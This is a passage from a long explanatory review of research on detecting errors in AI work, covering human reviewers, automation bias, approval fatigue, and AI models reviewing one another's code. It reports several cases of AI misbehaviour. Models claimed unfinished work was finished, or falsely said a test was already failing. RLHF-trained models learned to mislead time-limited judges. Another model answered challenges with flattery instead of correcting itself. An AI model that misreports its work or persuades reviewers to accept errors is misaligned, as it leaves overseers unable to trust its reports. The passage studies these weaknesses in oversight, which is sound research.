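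Greenblatt attributes this behavior to training on tasks whose graders could not tell finished work from work that only looked finished. He does not think the models were deliberately sabotaging the work. This is an experienced user's account, not a measurement, and he says his use is unusual. He gives models very hard tasks and leaves them to run for a long time, which probably makes the problem more common.

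Several readers reported similar trouble. One said that Opus 4.6 introduced a regression several times a week and then claimed, without checking, that the test had already been failing. Others disagreed about what the behaviour means, pointing out that models generally admit an omission when asked directly, which Greenblatt accepts. If so, routinely asking "did you do everything I asked?" would catch some of these failures with very little effort. Another objection was that the failures mostly reflect a lack of skill, which companies have a strong commercial reason to fix.

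Another reply was that much work is hard to check only at first. Nobody can grade a strategy memo on the day it arrives, but after six months some of its predictions have come true or failed, and a company could use the results in training. That would help with forecasts and business advice, but less with mistakes that do irreversible damage within those six months.

Greenblatt also expected progress. In April 2026 he estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as demanding for the models of that time as current tasks were for current models. He thought it very likely to persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it. If he is right, most users will see the problem shrink, and it will remain in the work that reviewers are least able to check.

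### How capability can reduce hidden errors

A more capable model can make fewer hidden errors as well as fewer visible ones. In the BOBA-Bench experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 got through about twice as many chains without a regression or a silent miss as the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

One reason could be that stronger models follow the user's intent better. In the blocked-accounts program, everything the agent needed was in the code. An agent that asked itself what the company used the list for could have found the payment check, seen that it relied on binary search, and kept the list sorted. This does not help when the missing fact is not written down anywhere, but a capable agent may realise that it needs to ask.

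An agent can also make its errors easier to detect by explaining its work. If it had written in the pull request, "the list is no longer sorted; I have not checked whether anything relies on the order", a reviewer would have known what to look for. The explanation has to be candid, though, because one that isn't can make a failure harder to see, as the report on the asynchronous conversion did.

Greater capability also improves the checkers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and had AI systems review them. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest caught under 5% of even the blatant ones. A company that upgrades its reviewing model along with its coding model may therefore keep its detection rate up. It can't count on this, though, because Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was only slightly more useful than a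 small model for filtering solutions by strong models, since both missed most of the errors. Detection improves only if checkers improve faster than errors become harder to find, which may be the case in maths but not in research strategy.

### Systematic and random errors

How easily an error can be detected also depends on whether the model would repeat it. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into a systematic part (bias) and a random part (variance). A model that always chooses the same wrong answer has only systematic error, while one whose wrong answers vary from run to run has mostly random error. They call the random share of the total error "error-incoherence".

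For coding tasks, the researchers recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. If a test fails in a share f of the attempts, its total error is f, made up of f² systematic error and f(1 − f) random error.

| How often the test fails | Systematic part | Random part | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| One time in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

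On a single test, the random share rises whenever the model fails less often. A very reliable model can therefore have a high random share without behaving chaotically.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The clearest finding was that errors became more random the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, though the two groups had similar accuracy. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the questions themselves could explain this, because longer reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options.

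Results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions they were equally consistent or slightly less so, but that trend was noisy. In a toy task, small purpose-built networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Larger networks reduced their systematic error much faster than their random error, meaning they learned the right target before they could reach it reliably.

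Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM replied in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that consistency stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments, and that the ordinary meaning of "incoherent" made the results sound more reassuring than they were. One of the researchers agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. The measure also does not reveal intent, since, as co-author Sohl-Dickstein notes, a model that deceived its developers and one with an honest misunderstanding would both show up as systematically wrong.

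Random and systematic errors need different checks. If a model fails at random in 10% of runs, a second run will succeed after 90% of the failures, and comparing the two results will expose the problem. If the model misunderstands the task the same way every time, the runs will agree and give false reassurance. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the random part of the error shrank in proportion to the number of answers, but the systematic part did not change.

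*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) shows that errors in newer models can be largely systematic. When models marked items in an image, a second run of the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the errors. Comparing two runs of GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while comparing it with a different model exposed 14. The comparison with a different model also flagged more correct items. At the same overall acceptance rate, the same-model comparison exposed 6 errors and the different-model comparison exposed 9. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a second run of the same model catches only a minority of such errors.

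Random errors are harder to catch in trials before release than systematic ones. An error that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 trial runs, whereas a systematic error appears the first time somebody tries an input that triggers it. After release, running a task twice helps only if the results are compared before they take effect. For example, a company can discard one of two versions of a patch, but it can't take back a payment that the first run has already sent.

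## How well people detect errors in AI work

To measure how often people miss errors in AI work, researchers need outputs they already know to be right or wrong. They show these to human judges and count how many of the wrong ones the judges accept. Ordinary work has no answer key, so workplace studies usually show whether anyone checked, not how many errors the checkers missed.

### Training on human approval

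Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a common training method makes a model's errors harder for people to detect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. People rate a model's answers.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings.
3. Training makes answers with a high predicted rating more likely.

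This is the kind of training in which Bowkis and colleagues expect optimisation pressure.

In the question-answering task, a model received a question about a long story and two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the story but had only three minutes to judge the answer, far less than most people need to read the story. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult puzzle, and could write and run tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

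The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the puzzle's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that judges relied on a few simple tests of their own.

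| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after | Detection rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

After training, the models' answers were barely more correct, but judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. With two possible answers, random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The judges of the questions were not much better than chance before training, and were worse than chance after training with the task-specific reward.

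Judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result. In one puzzle, a cinema clerk starts with no change and sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program must work out whether everyone can get the right change. Both versions of the model got it wrong. The earlier version's program used the notes of the two previous customers without checking that there had been two, and the judge noticed. The later version's program didn't have this error and passed all five tests that the judge wrote. Wrong programs written after training also tended to be more tangled, so judges had to rely on tests instead of reading the code.

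Wen and colleagues then repeated the training but rewarded a model only for a correct answer or for a program that passed all the tests for its puzzle. The models were correct more often, and the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose much less than it had before. On the questions, the models' arguments were often unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and many judges chose "unsure".

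Both versions of the experiment used the same starting models and time limits, so the difference must come mainly from the reward. The study is therefore good evidence about training methods but poor evidence about capability, because the models that misled the judges were hardly more capable than before. It also can't show how much the time limits mattered, since no group of judges had more time.

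### An attempt to repeat the result

The study's evidence for ordinary training is weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two problems with the question-answering task. The reward model never received the story, so it could not tell true arguments from false ones. The model that answered the questions received only the opening of each story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. That model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could earn more reward only by sounding correct. When they reran the original training, it learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

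They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld most of the story, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text was the main obstacle to learning.

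According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters often lack the time to check long documents. That is true of some rating work, but the original paper didn't mention it, and readers thought the experiment tested standard training.

The critics did not repeat the part with human judges, so it remains unknown whether people would find the corrected model's remaining errors more convincing. Even if they did, they could still accept fewer wrong answers overall. Suppose judges accepted 70% of the corrected model's wrong answers, as they did after the original training with the general reward. The corrected model gives 28 wrong answers in every 100, so they would accept about 20. Before training, the model gave 51 wrong answers in every 100, and judges accepted 47% of them, or about 24.

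The programming result has held up somewhat better, since nobody has shown that it disappears in a corrected experiment. But about a third of the puzzles were too long for the model's input limit, and a tight limit on the length of its programs may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people. They note that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings, and OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was one such product.

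### Wrong answers where older models gave none

A model can also make errors harder to detect by answering questions it used to avoid. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. The researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and text that didn't answer the question.

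Suppose an older model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and avoids the other 50. A newer one gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and avoids 5. The newer model is right twice as often, but its user has 35 wrong answers to find instead of 20. The GPT models changed in a similar way. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared, and incorrect answers had replaced much of it.

In a separate study, people marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify. Otherwise, their checking was reliable at very few levels of difficulty. They could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject answers to those questions more often.

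This study comes closer than the RLHF experiment to testing capability itself, because the LLaMA and BLOOM families include pairs of models that differ only in whether they were further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, so much of the change came from the training method. But among the models without this training, the larger ones also gave more wrong answers, which suggests that scale had its own effect.

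That effect may be less worrying than it looks. Many of the early models' avoidant answers were stray text, not admissions of ignorance. Users would have recognised them as failures at once, so part of the trend is that hidden failures replaced obvious ones. Correct answers also increased. Most participants were not experts, and a chemist would probably catch more chemistry errors than they did.

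Research on newer models is incomplete. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the problems are. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that newer models answered almost every question correctly, and that models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each on a marking task for medical education. Several were flawless in one run and failed completely in another, so a teacher who had checked one good run would have learned little about the next.

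None of these three works tested whether people noticed the errors. They suggest that reviewers today face fewer wrong answers than reviewers did in 2023, but they don't show whether reviewers now catch a larger or smaller share of them.

### Why people check a reliable system less

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and in particular to check the system less because it is usually right. Checking less is sometimes sensible. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and catches half of all errors, and each error that gets through takes the reviewer 300 minutes to repair. If a share p of the outputs is faulty, a check saves an average of p × 0.5 × 300 = 150p minutes of repairs. This is more than the 10 minutes spent checking only if more than about 6.7% of the outputs are faulty.

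| | Less reliable AI | More reliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 20% | 2% |
| Average time a check saves | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Does the reviewer check? | Yes | No |
| Detection rate | 50% | 0% |
| Errors that get through, per 1,000 outputs | 100 | 20 |

Here greater capability alone lowers the detection rate, because people no longer look for errors. The errors are no harder to see, and reward training has not taught the model to hide them. Even so, fewer errors get through overall.

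A problem arises when someone other than the reviewer bears the consequences of errors. If the company loses 30,000 minutes to each error, checking an output from the more reliable system saves the company 300 minutes on average. The company would want the reviewer to check every output, but the reviewer still loses time by doing so.

Making reviewers answer for what they approve should narrow that gap. Le and Kunz tested this in *When humans stop thinking*, with six experiments on 1,370 people. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency who had to approve or reject four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. They knew the shop's opening hours and that it offered free shipping on orders over $50. Two posts were accurate, one claimed that the shop never closed, and one promised free shipping on every order. One group was told to verify everything thoroughly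 and justify their decisions to a manager. The other group was told that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look at the posts.

People who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency. Each extra point of complacency was associated with about 75% higher odds of approving the post with false opening hours and about 60% higher odds of approving the one with a false shipping offer. Complacency made no clear difference to approval of the accurate posts. The complacent participants therefore went wrong where checking would have helped, rather than approving every kind of post more readily.

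The effect of the instructions was probably small. The two groups' average feelings of accountability differed by only 0.44 points on the scale. By the paper's estimates, a difference of that size would raise the odds of approving the false opening hours by about 7% through complacency. The analysis is also based on how accountable people felt, not on which instructions they received. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever their instructions.

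A second experiment, with 160 retail workers, gave similar results. They received an AI-written report which claimed that customers liked the colour options, although no customer had mentioned them. Neither experience in retail nor readiness to use AI had a clear effect on complacency. Le and Kunz also found that low accountability did more damage when the task was complex and people had a lot to do.

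Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* says this research shows that workers failed to check because nobody was paying attention to the errors. More precisely, the experiments are about whether people expect to be held accountable for the errors. They do not vary how often the AI is right, so they can't show how much checking declines as AI improves. The results are mainly relevant to how employers organise the work.

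Surveys suggest that a lot of AI output goes unchecked. According to Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026), 35% of more than 1,000 American workers said they reviewed it rarely or only occasionally. The survey came from a company that sells an AI tool for writing résumés, and the answers cover trivial uses as well as important ones. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* draws on a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which complacent reliance on AI was common and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Hidden use makes review harder because colleagues can't adjust their checks if they don't know AI was used.

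Some companies may be unintentionally weakening accountability. Fortune (2026) reports Boston Consulting Group research in which nearly a third of managers presented AI as a teammate or employee. Staff were more likely to blame an AI presented this way for mistakes. If the blame moves to the AI, an undetected error has less serious consequences for the human reviewer, who then has even less reason to check.

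A reviewer who suspects an error may still be persuaded to accept it. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals from the same consultancy challenged mistakes in a model's output. The model responded with more persuasion, including flattery, instead of correcting itself.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

The maintainers in METR's study had agreed to review every AI patch they were given, and they rejected about half of those that had passed their tests. On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, nobody guarantees such a review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. They also compared agents with people in projects that had pull requests from both.

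| Recorded review | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the first column, a person visibly took part in fewer than one review in six. In the shared projects, people took part almost equally often whether the author was an agent or a person, so low human participation there can't be a special reaction to AI code. It seems to be how these projects handle pull requests in general.

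People's behavior in the reviews differed more. In the shared projects, people reviewed 16.5% of human pull requests without any AI reviewer, compared with 5.7% of agents' pull requests. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2% on human ones. Someone who gives such an instruction has taken part in the review but may not have read the code.

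These records can both undercount and overcount human review. A maintainer may read a change carefully and merge it without a comment, which Duma and colleagues have to count as no review, while a comment that says only "looks good to me" counts as human review. The study also doesn't adjust for the size of the changes or follow them after the merge, so it measures how much attention people gave the changes, not how well they detected errors.

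Developers report reviewing AI pull requests more strictly than human ones. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each the same questions about both kinds. About 65% said they started with less trust in the AI ones. If some uncertainty remained after review, 43.9% would block an AI pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human one. For AI pull requests, more respondents also wanted to work through the critical cases themselves, and fewer considered test coverage sufficient evidence. These are sensible habits for catching subtle failures, though respondents were describing their own behaviour and may have overstated their care.

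*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds may reflect greater care, or code that needed more repairs.

Being wary of AI code does not necessarily help people judge it. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. Whether the change was labelled as written by a person or an AI had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

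This finding bears more directly on capability than the survey does. People give more capable agents bigger, more complicated jobs, so reviewers may miss a larger share of the errors simply because the changes are more complex. The same would happen with equally complex changes by human programmers. A team could therefore avoid part of the problem by asking agents for small changes, though it would have to review more of them.

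### Approving more than anyone can read

The reviewer of a pull request sees a finished change, but an agent that acts while it works can do harm before it finishes, for instance by deleting a file or sending a payment. Many agents therefore ask the user for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that relying on people this way wears them out.

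One reason people miss errors is the volume of information they would have to check. To judge an agent's request for approval properly, the user may need to know the agent's plan, what it has already done, which tools it is using and what the last one returned. The agent produces all this faster than anyone can read it, and the user usually has other work to do. The paper describes "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them.

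Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one of the requests would cause harm. A user who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time. Careful review almost always leads to the same approval as a quick click, so the user gets very little practice in recognising harmful requests.

Users under this kind of pressure take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests.

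Reviewers may also become less skilled over time. The paper takes up Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Developers who rarely write code may come to know too little about their own program to notice that a payment check relies on a sorted list, and beginners may never learn enough to notice it.

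This position paper draws on existing studies and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence on lost skills comes from quite different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so the size of the effect on code review is uncertain. The argument about volume is stronger, because agents can already produce more than a person can read. Volume is also tied to capability, since a more capable agent can work longer and take more steps without help. But the owner decides how many agents to run, how often they must check with a person, and how much time reviewers get.

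Poor reviewing could also affect later models, because developers may use people's approvals as training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of weak oversight.

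## How well AI reviewers detect errors

When people have too little time to review AI work, a company can give the job to a second AI system. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that a code review by Claude Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes on average. The review's value depends largely on whether the reviewer misses the same errors as the AI that did the work.

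### Independent and shared mistakes

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer catches nothing new and 10% still get through. In general, the share that gets past both is 1% + r × 9%, where r is the correlation between their misses (0 if independent, 1 if identical). At r = 0.5 the share is 5.5%, so the second reviewer catches fewer than half of the errors the first missed.

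The same applies to an author and a reviewer. A reviewer that would have made the author's mistake is unlikely to object to it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models share their mistakes. They started from error consistency, a measure that other researchers had introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people:

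k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models "agree" on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the formula subtracts the agreement expected from independent models. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 95% of questions, k = (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.72. On 1,000 questions, each of these models makes 100 mistakes, and they share 75 of them, compared with an expected 10 if they were independent.

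Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and another gives "no" a probability of 51%, CAPA treats them as nearly alike, whereas error consistency counts them as disagreeing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

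Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that were more similar to it as measured by CAPA, even after the researchers adjusted for how accurate those models were. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. A likely reason is that a judge without an answer key accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The preference was generally weaker in larger judges, but it didn't disappear.

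Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 openly available models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. If it continues, AI reviewers will become less independent of AI authors just as people come to rely on them more.

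### Newer judges

Those 130 models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges. Each judge picked the better answer in each of 400 pairs, and a reference label gave the correct choice. The "independent judges" column shows how many fully independent judges would supply as much information as the group. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation r, this number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

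| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, so the three combined were worth little more than one judge. Adding weaker judges made the group more independent but also added mistakes, and the majority vote of all eleven was slightly worse than that of the three strongest.

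Part of this correlation may come from wrong labels. If the reference answer for a pair is wrong, every good judge will appear to make a mistake on that pair. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges that scored 92% and whose real mistakes were completely independent would still show a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels and found it small, but they used the weaker judges, which make so many real mistakes that a few wrong labels barely affect the correlation.

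Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different and cheaper kind of AI judge, though disagreement among the human raters may again be part of the reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, found that the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had almost unrelated error patterns over 62 tasks (a correlation of 0.12), while the weaker models had very similar ones (0.90). One pair of models on a small set of tasks is weak evidence against the trend, but it does show that two strong models can have different weaknesses.

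### Ten models review one another's code

Cuadron and Gupta asked models to review code, which none of the experiments above did. They used work from BOBA-Bench, in which agents often reported faulty code as finished and then built on it. They took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. Each of the ten models then judged all 2,180 implementations.

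The reviewers worked on a fresh copy of the program, where they could write and run tests. They had up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time per review, and could accept, reject or abstain. They were not given the name of the model that had written the code or the hidden tests that determined whether the code was correct. The table shows six of the ten reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J |
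|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

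Youden's J combines both kinds of mistake in one number. It is the share of wrong code that a reviewer rejects, plus the share of correct code that it accepts, minus one. A perfect reviewer scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that tosses a coin (0.5 + 0.5 − 1). Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, scored about 0.23 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.15, so it rejected wrong code only 15 percentage points more often than correct code. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong code, but it rejected correct code almost as often.

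The difference would be even larger in ordinary use, because most submissions are correct. If 50 of 1,000 submissions were wrong, Claude Opus 5.5 would catch about 12 of them and send back 74 correct ones. GPT-6 Astra would catch about 30 but send back about 555 correct ones, so a team would soon stop reading its objections.

Being able to run code did not help reviewers much. In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewer's own tests ran and exercised the code, but those reviews were no more accurate than the rest. In a related check, four models wrote tests from the description alone. The developers' correct code passed these tests only 30% to 56% of the time, so the tests often required something the developers had never intended. The AI-written descriptions may explain some of this, because if a description allows two readings and the hidden tests accept only one, a reviewer cannot tell which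 one.

The reviewers also accepted their own code more often than other models' code, although they weren't told which code was theirs. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected correct code much less often when it was their own. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. These results fit Goel and colleagues' finding about similar models. They are a good reason to use a different model as the reviewer, though a different model would still have missed most of the errors.

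### Real bugs that AI reviewers found

Other measurements are much more encouraging. OpenAI researchers were testing models as code critics in 2024. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that work and an earlier study as showing that critic models catch more bugs but often nitpick.

The strongest recent result comes from Yang and colleagues, who collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the rest were found after it. The researchers gave an agent the proposed change and the project as it stood at the time, without telling it that the change contained a bug. The agent listed its concerns in order of severity, and three AI judges decided whether any of them described the bug.

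Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The 64.2% figure matters more for subtle failures, because those bugs had already passed human review.

Combining the human reviews with Claude's would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. The 50% figure for human reviewers comes from how the researchers built the benchmark, which leaves out bugs that nobody has ever found. The results therefore don't show that people catch 50% of bugs and Claude 72%.

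Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, report a much lower figure. The best of their nine review systems found about a third of 174 known defects. All of these defects had got into the program, and the models were older. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of them, and 33.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. The set-ups differ, so a match this close is partly luck, but it suggests that most of the gap between the two results comes from newer models and from the easier bugs in the larger benchmark.

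Pereira and colleagues also show why it is risky to judge a reviewer by how sensible its comments sound. AI judges rated 78% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, as useful, but the product found only 8.1% of the defects.

### Why the same model did so differently

Both large experiments included Claude Opus 5. It found 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed but accepted 89% of the wrong code from BOBA-Bench. The difference must come mainly from what it had to review and what counted as success.

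Yang and colleagues counted a review as successful if any comment matched the known bug. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change, and nobody counted how many of the non-matching comments were mistaken. Every change in the benchmark contained a bug, so reviewers were never penalized for raising concerns about correct code. False alarms are common in practice. Lin and colleagues, in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), examined 31,073 comments by the review agent CodeRabbit, along with developers' replies, and found that developers had rejected 56.3% of the comments. In BOBA-Bench, a reviewer had to decide whether its concerns justified a rejection, which is harder than listing them.

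The two benchmarks also differ in who wrote the code. AI agents wrote the wrong implementations in BOBA-Bench and had mostly fixed the errors they could recognise, so the remaining errors were of a kind that AI models overlook. The changes in Yang and colleagues' benchmark go back to 2015, so people must have written many of them, and a model may find it easier to spot a mistake it would not have made. If so, the 72% overstates how well the same reviewer would do on code by other AI agents. A fair test would have the reviewer check human and AI code written for the same tasks, with the same kinds of fault.

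Detection also depends heavily on the kind of fault. In Yang and colleagues' data, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines. Large changes were harder to review than small ones, and so were bug fixes, perhaps because the agent mainly checked whether the fix worked. On 800 further tasks from two very large private codebases, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the change, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference accounted for only a fifth of the gap. Some of the open-source fixes may also have been in the models' training data, whereas the private code could not have been.

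A reviewer who reads only the changed lines can't see hidden dependencies, such as the payment check's reliance on a sorted list.

Errors that researchers plant can be far easier for AI reviewers to find than natural ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 samples. Their F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of comments that were correct, was 0.847 on planted errors and 0.066 on real pull requests. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can find real ones.

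### What the reviewer can check against

Most of the defective patches that Guo and colleagues studied left out something the request required. In one example from Django, a search option should accept only True and False, so an agent added a check meant to reject everything else, along with a test. The patch edits the right place and looks complete, but the check still accepts the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to True.

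Guo and colleagues tested what a fairly weak reviewer would need to catch such cases by giving six models patches by GPT-5.4 with different kinds of supporting evidence. With well-organised but unchecked notes, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective patches but also rejected 62% of the good ones. With the results of the official tests, it judged all 122 patches correctly, and even Llama-3.1-8B, a very small model, caught 98% of the defective patches and rejected no good ones.

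The official tests define which patches count as correct, so in a sense those reviewers had the answer, and Guo and colleagues present the result as an upper limit for that reason. They then replaced the official tests with automatic checks for coding errors and with model-written tests, keeping only tests that failed on the old code. Llama-3.1-8B judged the patches that these checks did not settle. This system caught 76% of the defective patches and rejected 66% of the good ones, a difference of 10 points, which is a smaller difference than Claude Opus 5.5 achieved in BOBA-Bench. Passing one of the new tests was only weak evidence that a patch was correct, since 30% of the patches that passed were correct, compared with 26% of all the patches.

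Being able to run code is not enough if the reviewer must guess what the code is supposed to do. Official tests define the intended behavior independently, whereas a reviewer's own tests can repeat the code author's misunderstanding. More reviewers don't help much either. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, using several agents raised detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Instructing a single agent to explore the code more widely raised it by up to 5.8% at 10% more cost.

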